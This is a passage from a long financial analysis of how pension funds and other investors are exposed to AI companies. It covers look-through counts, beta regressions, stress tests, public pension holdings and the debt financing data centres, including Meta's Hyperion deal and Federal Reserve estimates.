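| Listed property companies | About 10%, data centres |
| Infrastructure | 10–30% |

The AI exposure that a shares-only review misses depends on the mix of assets. For its stress tests, MSCI uses a hypothetical portfolio with 35% in global shares, 24% in US Treasuries, 12% in investment-grade corporate bonds, 13% in private equity, 10% in US property and 6% in smaller holdings of other debt. On Meketa's percentages, AI shares make up about 13% of that portfolio. Private equity adds between 1.3 and 3.3 percentage points, property about 1 point, and the Treasuries and corporate bonds about 1 more. The total is between 16% and 19%, so a manager who counted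 only listed shares would miss three to six points.

Those extra points do not all carry the same risk. Bonds from a large cloud company normally fall much less than its shares, so multiplying the whole 16–19% by a 20% fall would overstate the loss.

Adding up exposure by asset class can also hide how much a portfolio depends on a single company. Benham and MacLellan point out that the same few hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies that buy most AI equipment, appear in many parts of a large portfolio. A pension fund may own a hyperscaler's shares and bonds, lend to it through a private credit fund, and own a data centre it rents and a power plant that sells it electricity. Suppose a fund has 3% of its money in one company's shares, 0.4% in its bonds and 0.6% in a building the company leases. Each of the three managers may be within a 3.5% limit on any one company, while 4% of the whole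 fund depends on it.

Even a perfect look-through misses indirect exposure through data centre builders and other businesses that depend on AI spending. The 4.8% loss in the example is calculated as if these businesses keep their value when AI stocks fall.

### Beta

Beta can pick up some of that indirect dependence, because it comes from how the portfolio has actually moved. The manager needs no list of holdings, only a record of returns. For each week over the past two years, say, the manager pairs the portfolio's return with the return of a basket of AI stocks, and then fits a straight line through the points. This is a regression:

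r(portfolio) = α + β × r(AI basket) + ε

Here r is the return in a given week, α is the portfolio's average return in a week when the basket does not move, and ε is the difference between the portfolio's actual return that week and its value on the fitted line. The slope, β, is the portfolio's beta to AI. It equals the covariance of the two returns divided by the variance of the basket's return.

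If the portfolio in the example has a β of 0.35, it tends to lose 7% when AI stocks fall by 20%, rather than the 4.8% implied by its 24% weight in AI shares. Those shares account for 0.24 of the β if they move one for one with the basket. The other 0.11 comes from the remaining 76% of the portfolio, which must fall by about 2.9% when AI stocks fall by 20%. That 0.11, or 2.2 percentage points of loss, is a rough sign of indirect exposure.

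This estimate is very rough, because shares also fall together for reasons unrelated to AI. A rise in interest rates can hurt a supermarket and a chipmaker in the same week, and a regression on AI stocks alone attributes both falls to AI. In the example, 36% of the portfolio is in shares of companies outside AI. If those shares usually move by 0.25% for every 1% move in AI stocks, because the same economic news affects both, they add 0.09 to the beta. General market risk would then explain most of the 0.11 gap, and the portfolio might have hardly any indirect exposure to AI.

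The usual remedy is to put the whole market into the regression as well:

r(portfolio) = α + β₁ × r(AI basket) + β₂ × r(market) + ε

β₁ is now the portfolio's move with AI stocks in weeks when the market as a whole does the same thing. This works well for a small industry. It works badly for AI, which is such a large part of the market that the two returns on the right-hand side are hard to tell apart.

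Suppose, to use invented but plausible numbers, that AI stocks are twice as volatile as other stocks and have a correlation of 0.5 with them. If AI is 10% of the market, the correlation between the AI basket and the market is 0.64. If AI is 40%, the correlation is 0.90, and the two move differently in few weeks. The higher correlation nearly doubles the margin of error on β₁, for example from 0.05 to 0.09, which is almost as big as the gap the manager was trying to explain.

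More data would narrow the margin, but β₁ would still not show most savers how exposed they are to an AI crash. Suppose the share fund in the example tracks the market and the other 40% of the portfolio is cash. The portfolio then moves by exactly 0.6% for each 1% move in the market, so the regression gives a β₂ of 0.6 and a β₁ of zero, even though 24% of the money is in AI shares. A β₁ of zero means that the investor has no more AI than the market has for the same amount of market risk, but the investor could still lose money in an AI crash. The cruder regression on AI stocks alone is more useful for judging that risk, as long as the manager remembers that its result also reflects everything else that moves shares.

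Private assets cause a different error because funds value private equity and property less often than listed shares. The recorded value may not change in the week that AI stocks fall, so a regression on weekly returns would give a private stake in an AI developer a beta close to zero. A pension fund could lower its measured beta by moving money from listed AI companies to unlisted ones, without becoming any safer.

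### What fell in the summer 2026 correction

AI stocks had already fallen sharply once in 2026, over the five weeks to 28 July. In its August study of that fall, MSCI used beta to mean how far a stock moves with the whole stock market, rather than with an AI basket. Beta is one of several factors, or traits shared by many stocks, that MSCI uses to explain returns. Another is momentum, which is high for stocks that have recently risen a lot.

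The AI stocks with high beta and high momentum fell the most. Between 22 June and 28 July, MSCI's beta factor lost 6.4% in the United States, 7.4% in Korea and 4.0% in Taiwan, while its momentum factor lost 3.0% to 4.9% across the three markets. These figures are estimates of the loss associated with each trait, separate from other influences such as a stock's industry.

Beta was high in almost all ten of MSCI's AI activities, so a manager could not have used it alone to tell which AI stocks to worry about. Momentum did distinguish between the activities. Only hardware, data centre infrastructure and energy providers had positive momentum going into the fall, and they then fell hardest. AI software applications, which had lagged, rose.

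Two portfolios with the same AI share could therefore have had very different returns over the summer. Hardware fell by about 20% and software applications gained about 11%, so a portfolio with 24% in AI hardware would have lost about 4.8% from that holding. A portfolio with 12% in AI hardware and 12% in AI software would have lost 2.4% from hardware and gained 1.3% from software, for a net loss of about 1.1%. A look-through gives an AI share of 24% for both. This is a good reason to follow MSCI's advice to map AI exposure layer by layer. A manager can also run the regression with separate baskets for hardware and software, although each extra basket that moves with the market makes the estimates less certain.

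Betas estimated in calmer periods may be a poor guide to a fall this fast. At the end of June, MSCI's measure of crowding in high-beta stocks, which tracks how many investors have bought into them, was 1.5 standard deviations above normal. When many funds own the same shares with borrowed money, a fall forces some of them to sell, which pushes the price down for the rest. Several hedge funds with large AI positions took heavy losses that summer and cut their borrowing. A regression on data from the months before would have included few weeks like that.

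MSCI concluded that investors were leaving a crowded trade rather than losing faith in AI spending, mainly because the companies whose shares fell most had not been overspending. Hardware companies' sales had grown by roughly 35% over the previous year and their capital expenditure by about 13%. Data centre infrastructure companies' sales had grown by 30% and their capital expenditure by 3%. Cloud computing was the only activity in which capital expenditure had clearly grown faster than revenue. Hardware and other infrastructure stocks had also been close to their most expensive in five years relative to the book value of their assets, though not relative to expected earnings.

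The crowding data are convincing, but the spending figures don't rule out a scare about capital expenditure. Chipmakers' sales depend on cloud companies' capital expenditure, so investors who expected the cloud companies to cut back would sell chipmakers first, however little the chipmakers spent on their own factories. The growth figures cover the previous twelve months, so they don't include the future orders that investors feared would not come.

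The cause of the rout matters to anyone measuring exposure. A crowded trade mostly hurts the stocks that hedge funds own in common, and prices may recover once the funds finish selling. A cut in AI spending would affect suppliers worldwide and could last for years.

### Stress tests

MSCI had modelled a cut of that kind in a stress test nine days before it published the summer study. In a stress test, the manager chooses an event, which may never have happened before, and estimates its effect on the portfolio. MSCI's *Scenario Analysis* (2026) covers two events, one bad for AI's leading companies and one good for the companies that use AI.

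The test starts with shocks to a few factors, such as the semiconductor industry or the Korean stock market. MSCI chose them using historical data and its own judgement. Its model then uses past correlations to work out how far all the other factors would move. Each country's shares fall by an amount that depends on their sensitivity to the world market, to each industry, to traits such as momentum and to the country's own factor. The model reprices bonds, property and private assets in a similar way, and the weighted results add up to a gain or loss for the whole portfolio.

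| | AI supply-chain repricing | Broadening AI participation |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed event | Hyperscalers' capital spending disappoints | AI moves from construction to everyday use |
| Most affected | Korean memory makers, Taiwanese chip foundries, European chip-equipment makers | Companies that adopt AI, especially machinery makers |
| Why the market becomes less concentrated | The leaders fall | Other companies catch up |
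| US Treasuries | Prices rise and cushion the loss | Yields rise, which costs a little |
| Global shares | −13% | +7% |
| Whole portfolio | −6% | +3% |

The portfolio is the hypothetical one described above, with 35% in global shares. The prices are from 24 July 2026, and the results leave out interest and dividends.

In the bad scenario, Korean shares lose 52%, four times as much as global shares. An investor who had moved 5% of a portfolio from a global fund into Korea to depend less on American technology would lose 2.6% of the portfolio on that holding, compared with about 0.7% if the money had stayed in the global fund. Korea's memory makers sell to the same American cloud companies, so buying their shares doesn't add a new source of income. MSCI concluded that duration, the sensitivity of a bond's price to interest rates, might protect a portfolio where geographic diversification could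 not. Long-dated government bonds have high duration.

Shares account for about 4.6 percentage points of the 6% loss, because they are 35% of the portfolio and fall by 13%. The other 1.4 points or so come from the rest of the portfolio, even after the gain on Treasuries, so private equity, property and corporate debt together must lose more than Treasuries gain. A look-through would have missed most of this loss. AI companies' listed shares are only about 13% of the portfolio on Meketa's count, so they would have to fall by about 46% to cause a 6% loss on their own.

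MSCI's model has no industry for "companies that adopt AI", so MSCI used machinery as a stand-in in the good scenario. Machinery shares tend to rise with construction and engineering shares (a correlation of 0.72) and chemicals (0.50), and to move against IT services and software (−0.55). They also gained during the first week of a software sell-off that began on 27 January 2026. This is reasonable evidence that machinery and software trade in opposite directions, but weaker evidence that machinery makers will profit from AI, which the 7% gain partly depends on.

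A more serious weakness of the bad scenario is its assumption that Treasuries rally. They often do when investors are worried about growth, but in October 2026 Walla blamed the fall in AI shares partly on rising interest rates, which also reduce the value of bonds. In a related test, MSCI looked at a fall in the value of hyperscalers during stagflation, when growth is weak and inflation high. The portfolio lost about 11%, nearly twice as much as in the bad scenario. A manager who runs only the first test could conclude that government bonds are a dependable defence against an AI crash, but MSCI's results suggest that the protection they offer depends on inflation.

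MSCI says that neither scenario is a forecast and gives no probabilities, so a stress test is of little use for judging how likely a 6% loss is. But it is the only one of the three methods that can cover an event with no precedent in the returns, and it requires managers to write down which assets they expect to fall together.

### What US public pension funds hold

Equable Institute's *Equable Analysis* (2026) estimates that pension funds for US state and local government workers had between $578.1 billion and $706.6 billion in AI-related companies on 30 June 2026, or 9% to 11% of their $6.42 trillion in assets. The institute published the estimate on 4 November, one day before the worst trading day of that week.

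Equable carried out a look-through of the 25 largest public pension funds from the outside, using Form 13F reports, in which large investors tell the US Securities and Exchange Commission each quarter which shares they hold. For funds that don't file the form, it made projections from their annual lists of shareholdings, according to Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’*. It then added up the funds' holdings in 51 large companies that it considers AI-related.

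The upper estimate has three parts, which Ehsan (2026), in *State Pension Funds Have at Least $578 Billion Riding on Tumbling AI*, sets out:

| Part of the upper estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
| Holdings reported by 24 of the 25 largest funds | About $396 billion |
| Listed shares that funds did not report in detail | About $180 billion |
| Private equity and corporate debt | About $130 billion |

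The first two parts add up to $576 billion, almost exactly the lower estimate. So the lower estimate seems to cover only listed shares, and the upper one seems to add a guess at private equity and debt. Only the $396 billion comes from holdings that the funds reported.

Chief Investment Officer attributes the whole range to the 25 largest funds, but that seems inconsistent with the other figures. Those funds own about two-thirds of all public pension assets, or some $4.3 trillion, according to Randazzo. If they held $578 billion to $707 billion in AI companies, their average exposure would be 13% to 16%, but only four of them were above 13% in Equable's ranking. The range is much more plausible as an estimate for all state and local funds, which is how Equable presents it.

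The total depends as much on the list of 51 companies as on the data. Chief Investment Officer noted that Equable did not define "AI-related", and about 85% of the money is in 15 companies, including Apple and Tesla as well as Nvidia, Broadcom and Micron. Pension funds held $47.3 billion of Nvidia and $42.5 billion of Apple. A stricter analyst might exclude Apple from the total because it earns most of its money from phones. Still, the 51 companies made up 35.1% of the listed shares that funds reported, close to Meketa's 37% for global shares.

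InvestmentNews' *Public pensions still $1.13T short despite best funded status since 2009* reported a slightly lower estimate from Equable in the summer, of 8% to 10% of assets, or $513 billion to $642 billion, which Equable thought was probably an undercount. That estimate used first-quarter filings for 23 of the 25 largest funds. Rising share prices must explain part of the later increase, since AI hardware stocks roughly doubled in the first half of the year, and better coverage may explain another part.

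The national average doesn't show how widely exposure varies between funds. The table lists the ten largest exposures as a share of assets, as reported by Chief Investment Officer, and how much each fund would lose if its AI holdings fell 20% and nothing else moved.

| Pension fund | AI holdings | Share of assets | Loss from a 20% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado public employees | $14.3 billion | 18.7% | 3.7% |
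| Minnesota State Board of Investment | $18.6 billion | 17.4% | 3.5% |
| New York City funds | $42.5 billion | 14.8% | 3.0% |
| New York State teachers | $23.8 billion | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| New York State Common Retirement Fund | $34.1 billion | 11.5% | 2.3% |
| Florida State Board of Administration | $26.3 billion | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| Wisconsin Investment Board | $16.5 billion | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| California teachers | $46.2 billion | 11.0% | 2.2% |
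| Ohio public employees | $12.7 billion | 10.7% | 2.1% |
| California public employees | $65.2 billion | 10.4% | 2.1% |

Florida's $3.4 billion sale looks small next to these figures. Even if the fund had sold only AI stocks, they would have dropped from 11.1% of its portfolio to about 9.7%. If it sold the same proportion of every stock it held, and AI companies made up 35% of its stock holdings, the drop was about half a percentage point.

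Headlines overstate how much single companies matter to these funds. *'There is no escaping'* (John, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell by 47% during the autumn. A 47% fall from the June value of the funds' Nvidia holdings would have cost them about $22 billion, or 0.35% of their total assets. Their actual loss since June was smaller because the shares started falling from a higher price. The danger for a pension fund is that shares in Nvidia's customers, suppliers and rivals fall at the same time.

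Retired workers would not usually bear the loss. Ehsan explains that most public pensions promise a fixed payment, so when the assets fall short, governments have to pay in more, and taxpayers and sometimes current workers cover the difference. None of the three methods measures this exposure, because it lies outside the portfolio. Randazzo warns that a crash in AI stocks would also cut states' income and capital gains tax revenue, so they would have less money just when their pension funds needed more.

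## AI exposure through bonds, bank loans and private credit

A pension fund that owns no technology shares can still lose money if AI falls short of expectations, because it may have lent to the companies that build data centres. It may own their bonds or have invested in a private credit fund, which makes loans to companies without going through banks or the public bond market. Life insurers are in a similar position because they invest much of their customers' money in debt.

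Jared Gross of J.P. Morgan Asset Management told Institutional Investor that the sums going into AI had "overwhelmed some traditional models of portfolio construction and diversification". Investors who follow those models spread their money across shares, corporate bonds, property and infrastructure because each is supposed to earn returns from a different source. Gross argues that AI now links them. Private credit funds lend to data centres, and bonds from companies such as Meta and Amazon are a growing part of investment-grade credit, the debt that rating agencies consider least likely to default. If those companies cut their AI spending, landlords, lenders and shareholders could all lose income at once.

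Gross's firm found little AI exposure in property funds that own flats, shops and offices, or in many infrastructure funds that focus on power distribution. Government bonds and short-dated debt have almost none, though they earn little. Investors can still diversify, but they have to check what each fund owns.

Data centre property trusts, listed companies that own the buildings and collect the rent, offer some support for Gross's argument. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) finds that their beta to the S&P 500 rose from roughly 0.5 to around 1 by 2025, so what was a fairly defensive investment now moves about as much as the market. But the trusts moved as closely with non-AI shares as with AI shares, so AI alone does not explain the change.

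### Why the builders borrow

Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for their data centres out of their own earnings. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent about $97 billion on capital projects in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh's September draft puts the 2026 total at more than $800 billion, which would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. Chipmakers, by contrast, were still paying for their own expansion, according to a November paper by Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis researchers, described in EconoTimes' *Data center builders rely more on debt, St. Louis Fed paper says* (2026).

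Van Nieuwerburgh projects $10.3 trillion of US investment in AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032. He estimates that a campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion and that companies will complete 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, which comes to about $7.5 trillion. The other $2.8 trillion or so would go into campuses that open later. Total investment would average 3.63% of GDP a year. In his March draft, he estimated railroad investment between 1865 and 1890 at about 2.4% of GDP, and investment in the telecoms boom of 1996 to 2003 at 0.8%.

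The projection depends on how many of the planned data centres companies build. Van Nieuwerburgh's own total was $8.2 trillion in March. It is also a forecast of spending, part of which companies will pay for with cash.

Outside investors will supply much of the rest. Morgan Stanley forecast that hyperscalers' extra computing needs would cost $2.9 trillion over 2025–2028, with about $800 billion coming from private credit and only $200 billion from corporate bonds (reported by Van Nieuwerburgh). Bonds have already exceeded that forecast. By October 2026, companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing that year, most of it from technology companies with investment-grade ratings, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a summary of the Federal Reserve's November report. Even if the two figures use different definitions of AI debt, ordinary bond funds have probably taken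 on more of it than Morgan Stanley expected.

Advanced computing accounted for about 31% of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023. It makes up a much smaller share of a broad bond fund, 2–4% by Meketa's estimate, because the fund also holds government debt, mortgages and older corporate bonds. That share will rise if AI companies keep borrowing at this rate while older bonds mature.

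### One data centre, from tenant to saver

Meta's Hyperion data centre is one of the largest projects, with about two gigawatts of capacity at a cost of around $30 billion. Meta owned all of it at first, then sold 80% to the private credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025. Debt therefore pays for about 90% of the project, whereas Meta's own leverage ratio was 25% at the end of 2025.

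Beignet borrows through special-purpose vehicles, companies that exist only to own an asset and raise money against it. Meta will rent the entire campus, and its rent will pay the lenders. S&P rated the debt A+, one notch below Meta's rating, because the lenders are relying on Meta even though Meta is not the borrower.

PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond managers, bought nearly $18 billion of the bonds, about two-thirds of the issue, according to slides from Columbia Business School. Firms like PIMCO and Blue Owl mostly invest money for clients, including pension funds and insurers. A teacher's pension can therefore depend on whether Meta still wants the building in the 2040s, even if the pension fund owns no Meta shares.

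A look-through can easily miss these bonds. Beignet sold them under a rule that limits them to large institutions, so they are not in Bloomberg's main bond indexes, and Beignet does not have to file annual accounts with the US securities regulator. A pension fund that estimates its AI debt from those indexes would count none of the $27 billion.

### Who loses if the tenant leaves

Lenders wanted about twenty years of rent, but Meta did not want to commit to one campus for that long when AI hardware changes every few years. They settled on five four-year leases, from 2029 to 2049, with a residual value guarantee. Whenever a lease ends, Meta can give up all or part of the campus. Whatever it gives up is put up for sale, and if it sells for less than a minimum value set in the contract, Meta pays the difference.

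Suppose Meta leaves the whole campus when Beignet still owes $27 billion and the guaranteed minimum is also $27 billion. These simplified terms show the order in which the parties lose money. The table measures the owners' loss against the $30 billion cost.

| Sale price | Loss to Beignet's owners | Meta pays under the guarantee | Loss to lenders | Loss to lenders with no guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
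| $30 billion | None | None | None | None |
| $27 billion | $3 billion | None | None | None |
| $20 billion | $3 billion | $7 billion | None | $7 billion |
| $10 billion | $3 billion | $17 billion | None | $17 billion |

Blue Owl's investors lose first, along with Meta, which owns the other 20% of Beignet. Meta's guarantee then covers the shortfall, and PIMCO's clients lose only if Meta cannot pay. Without the guarantee, lenders would get back 37% of their money at a sale price of $10 billion.

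Lenders would need the guarantee most if demand for AI computing collapsed, which is also when it would be weakest. Meta would be most likely to leave then, other companies would have little use for a two-gigawatt campus, and Meta's profits might be falling. Van Nieuwerburgh also points out that hyperscalers own some of their data centres, so in a downturn they may move work into those and give up the ones they rent.

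Bondholders can lose money even when the borrower hasn't defaulted. Hyperion's bonds rose from $100 to $110 after the sale and later traded at $106. At that price, an investor who bought at $110 had lost about 3.6%, before interest, even though Meta was meeting all its obligations.

### Why the debt is missing from Meta's accounts

Beignet borrowed the $27 billion, so it is not Meta's debt. Meta has two large obligations to Beignet, the future rent and the guarantee, but US accounting rules let it keep both off its balance sheet for now. The leases have not started, Meta may not renew them, and it will pay under the guarantee only if it leaves.

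In a slump, Meta would have to either keep paying rent on the campus or leave and make up the shortfall between its sale price and the guaranteed minimum, and investors would find little warning of either in its accounts. Van Nieuwerburgh goes slightly too far in objecting that one of these two liabilities is certain to materialise, because Meta would owe nothing if it left and the campus sold for more than the minimum.

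The bonds yielded 6.58% at issue, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own debt. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the extra interest, which Meta will cover through higher rent, will exceed $5 billion over the life of the bonds. He thinks the benefit to Meta is much larger. Investors value Meta more like a fast-growing software company than a builder of infrastructure, and $27 billion of extra debt could lower both that valuation and its credit rating.

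Other companies have similar commitments. The rating agency Moody's found that hyperscalers had about $970 billion in lease commitments, of which $660 billion was not on their balance sheets, according to Van Nieuwerburgh.

### What the Federal Reserve counted

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, included a section on data centre borrowing in its *Financial Stability Report* of 13 November 2026. None of the previous five editions had one, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The report uses information up to 28 October, before the worst of the rout.

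| What the Fed counted | Amount |
|---|---|
| Debt issued for advanced computing in 2026, to October | More than $680 billion |
| Public debt for advanced computing still outstanding | More than $1.1 trillion |
| Debt on the balance sheets of seven companies | About $800 billion |
| Leases those seven have signed but not started | More than $1 trillion |
| The seven companies' guarantees and contract commitments | More than $2 trillion |
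| Exposure of the largest US bank holding companies | Close to $1 trillion |

The seven companies are Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that their combined debt had passed $800 billion by the middle of 2026, but Lichtenberg quotes Michael Barr, a Fed governor, as expecting it to pass that level before the end of the year.

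The $3 trillion in leases, guarantees and contracts is much larger than the recorded debt, and Barr said in a speech on 16 November that it had grown faster, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). But it overstates what the companies are likely to owe, because the Fed does not discount future payments and counts guarantees at the most they could cost. A company that will pay $10 billion a year for 15 years has $150 billion of commitments on this measure, although at a 6% interest rate they are worth about $97 billion today. However, the $3 trillion also includes take-or-pay contracts, which would still hurt a company whose AI business had failed, because it would have to pay whether or not it used what it had contracted for.

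The banks' $1 trillion covers large technology firms, data centre developers, special-purpose companies, private credit vehicles and utilities. A loan to Microsoft and a loan to a developer with one half-built data centre both count, though their risks are very different. "Exposure" probably also includes money that banks have promised but not yet lent. In a narrower count of business loans to AI-related companies in late 2025, the Chicago Fed found that large banks had committed about $450 billion, of which borrowers had drawn only $150 billion. The undrawn part still matters because companies tend to use their credit lines when other lenders cut lending.

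The Fed described the banking system as sound and resilient, and it tests large banks' exposures in its annual stress tests. The riskier debt from data centre projects is mostly held outside banks, by high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies and other private debt funds. Business development companies lend to smaller businesses, and many sell shares to ordinary savers. Some were already under strain. 樊 reports that their prices had fallen, investors were taking out more money than they put in, and funds were limiting withdrawals. Banks also lend to private credit funds, so losses there could still reach the banks.

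Most of these totals leave out some private lending. The $680 billion includes bonds sold only to large institutions, as Hyperion's were, but excludes deals that borrowers negotiate privately with a few investors, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Chicago Booth Review's *Money turning into pixels* puts private credit for AI at about $200 billion, which it describes as an estimate rather than an observed total.

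### Loans that depend on chips

Unlike Hyperion's lenders, who have Meta's backing, lenders to neoclouds, the specialist computing companies, often have to rely on the chips as collateral. Neoclouds have borrowed about $35 billion secured directly against processors and other assets, according to Chicago Booth Review. This is a small part of AI debt, but it is risky because processors lose value much faster than buildings, and a lender who seized them after a crash would be selling them when many others were also for sale.

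Chipmakers have started to take on some of this risk to help their customers buy. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy, until early 2032, data centre capacity that CoreWeave could not sell. Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel — and risk* (2026) describes a much larger plan that Nvidia announced in August 2026. Six Wall Street firms would raise more than $500 billion for Nvidia's customers, presumably from long-term investors such as insurers and pension funds. Nvidia might support the resale value of the equipment for up to 25% of a project. If it did so for all $500 billion, it would be responsible for up to $125 billion.

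Finance professors disagree about whether chipmakers' lending to their own customers makes a crash more dangerous. In Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* (2026), Jonathan Parker of MIT argues that it keeps more of the risk within the industry and away from banks and pension funds. Darrell Duffie of Stanford thinks the feedback between the providers and users of money makes the system more fragile. Campbell Harvey of Duke was undecided. The lending reminded him of Lucent and Nortel, telecoms equipment makers that financed their customers in the 1990s, but he noted that Nvidia has a stronger balance sheet than Lucent had and that its customer financing is small compared with its cash flow.

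Parker's argument holds for loans that Nvidia makes with its own money, but not for the $500 billion plan, in which outside investors would provide the money and bear any losses that Nvidia's support did not cover. Nvidia would also have to pay out on its guarantees just as its chip sales were falling.

### Why debt and share figures do not add up

Adding the $1.1 trillion of outstanding debt, the banks' $1 trillion and the $3 trillion of commitments to the $25.3 trillion of AI shares would count a lot of the same money several times.

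Suppose a joint venture builds a data centre for $10 billion. Its owners put in $1 billion and a private credit fund lends $9 billion. The fund got $5 billion of that from a bank and $4 billion from a life insurer. The technology company that rents the building will pay $15 billion over the lease.

| Figure that someone might report | Amount |
|---|---|
| Owners' stake | $1 billion |
| Private credit fund's loan | $9 billion |
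| Bank's loan to the fund | $5 billion |
| Insurer's investment in the fund | $4 billion |
| Technology company's lease commitment | $15 billion |
| Total | $34 billion |

The owners, the bank and the insurer put only $10 billion into the building, $9 billion of it through the fund. The lease payments will repay them, so adding the lease to the loan counts the same debt twice. The Fed's totals also overlap, because its bank figure includes lending to private credit vehicles and special-purpose companies. The Bank of England put hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion by combining debt with off-balance-sheet commitments, though the Fed warns that the two are not directly comparable.

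Even without double counting, a dollar of debt and a dollar of shares carry different risks. If a company has $90 billion of shares and $10 billion of bonds, and its business loses half its value, the shares fall by about 56% and the bonds can still be repaid in full. If Hyperion lost half its value and had no guarantee, Beignet's owners would lose everything and its lenders would lose about 44%. A manager therefore needs to know how much the fund has lent, who would be repaid before it, and who has guaranteed the debt.

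### How far losses could spread

The main reassurance is that the biggest borrowers are very profitable. The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026) reports that John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said in August he was "not as worried" about the borrowing because companies with high earnings were managing it. Gross also saw little sign of weakness among the major companies, but he thinks their strength could make the eventual problem bigger. Weak companies in earlier booms had to stop building when they ran out of money, while hyperscalers can keep going for longer and may build far more than customers will pay for.

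According to PREA Quarterly (2026), a journal for property investors, bonds such as Hyperion's have eased refinancing risk for some data centre owners by pushing back when they must find new lenders. Other projects still have equipment that loses value before its lease ends, or earn too little to service their debts.

Comparisons with earlier booms are less comforting than they were. In August, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo pointed out that data centre building was less than half the size of the US housing boom, which peaked at 6.6% of GDP. Under Van Nieuwerburgh's projection, data centre building would average more than half of that peak for eight years. The damage from a bust also depends on who holds the debt and how they financed it. Much of the danger in 2008 came from banks that had borrowed heavily to hold mortgage debt, whereas investors in AI projects include insurers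 and pension funds that can hold a bond for decades.

Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in March that it "would be premature" to conclude that AI infrastructure poses a systemic risk like past credit booms. He thought it more useful to ask under what conditions it could. His caution still seems right for banks, given the Fed's November assessment. It is harder to judge for private lenders, who disclose much less, and companies have borrowed hundreds of billions of dollars since then. In his September draft, he warned that the financing can make investors' exposures more correlated and harder to observe.

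That second problem could do damage even if few borrowers default. Barr warned that sell-offs can get worse when "it is hard to know where risk resides". If a bond fund's clients cannot tell how much data centre debt it holds, they may withdraw their money after any bad news about AI, and the fund may have to sell its safest bonds to pay them. Companies unconnected to AI would then pay more to borrow. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that circular financing makes it hard to gauge real demand for AI.

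The New York Fed surveyed 23 banks, funds and advisers in September and October, and 87% named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from half of the 20 it surveyed in the spring. Both samples were small, and the answers about AI also covered overpriced shares and AI-driven cyberattacks.

The AI Now Institute's *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks* proposes that policymakers protect pension funds from speculative securities linked to data centres, possibly by making the funds sell them. A broad ban could remove the wrong risk by forcing a fund to sell Hyperion's bonds, which Meta's guarantee protects, while letting it keep Meta's shares, which would lose value first. Requiring borrowers and private funds to disclose their leases, guarantees and largest tenants would help more, because pension funds could then see how much of their lending depends on the same few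 companies.

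## How index funds and fund flows tied savers to US stocks

An index fund buys every share in an index, so its investors own AI companies without having picked any. A widely repeated claim in November 2026 was that about 80% of the money that had flowed into shares worldwide that year had gone to the United States, the country with the biggest AI companies.

### Where the 80% figure comes from

Ruchir Sharma, who chairs Rockefeller International and founded the investment firm Breakout Capital, wrote in a column of 16 November that the US market had drawn 80% of global equity flows so far in 2026 (*The whole world has an unhealthy obsession with US stocks*, 2026). He added that this was double the long-term average and that no other country had ever drawn so much.

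Sharma names no data source in the Arabic edition of the column, which Al Bayan published a day later. He also doesn't explain which funds he counted, or whether a "US" flow is money going into funds based in the United States or into funds that buy American shares. *全球八成股市資金湧入美國* (2026), a report on an interview with him by the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, gives the same 80% for "the past year" and defines equity flows as net purchases by cross-border investors. That definition doesn't fit the column, where Sharma counts small investors inside the United States among the main buyers.

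His data probably came from EPFR, a firm that tracks money entering and leaving funds. In January, two of his colleagues at Breakout Capital cited EPFR for a similar claim in CFA Institute's *Shifting Tides in Global Markets* (2026). They wrote that more than three-quarters of the decade's equity fund flows had gone into US assets.

Bank of America, which also uses EPFR's data, published a much lower number three days before the column appeared. Its strategists estimated that equity funds worldwide were taking in money at a rate of $1.4 trillion a year, according to 金融界's *美国银行研报称全球股票基金今年流入1.4万亿美元创纪录* (2026). US equity funds accounted for $656 billion of that, or 47%. Technology funds took $222 billion and Korean funds $78 billion.

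Global funds could explain much of the gap, because they put about 65% of their money into American shares. But even if all the money outside the US and Korean funds had gone into global funds, and none into funds for Europe, China or Japan, the US would have received only about 78% of the total. The share could pass 80% in the extreme case where the technology funds were separate from the US funds and held almost nothing but American shares. It is safer to say that in 2026 funds dedicated to US shares took about half of the new money, and global funds put some of the rest into US shares too.

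The choice of data provider matters even more over short periods. For the week to 11 November, US funds took in the most money of any in the world according to the EPFR data used in Коммерсантъ's *Мировые инвесторы вложили в фонды акций США почти $64 млрд за неделю* (2026). But in the LSEG Lipper data used in Reuters' *Demand for European funds boosts global equity fund inflows to seven-week high* (2026), European funds took in more than five times as much as US funds.

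| Who gave the figure | Period | US share of inflows |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma | 2026 to mid-November | 80% |
| Sharma's colleagues, from EPFR | This decade, to about the end of 2025 | More than 75% |
| Bank of America | 2026, annualised | 47% |
| Коммерсантъ, from EPFR | Week to 11 November | 65% |
| Reuters, from Lipper | Week to 11 November | 13% |

Коммерсантъ treats money going into EPFR's US funds as investment in American companies, so EPFR's "US" label describes what a fund buys. Lipper may instead sort funds by where they are based. An Irish fund that tracks the S&P 500 would then count as European, which would explain some of the difference.

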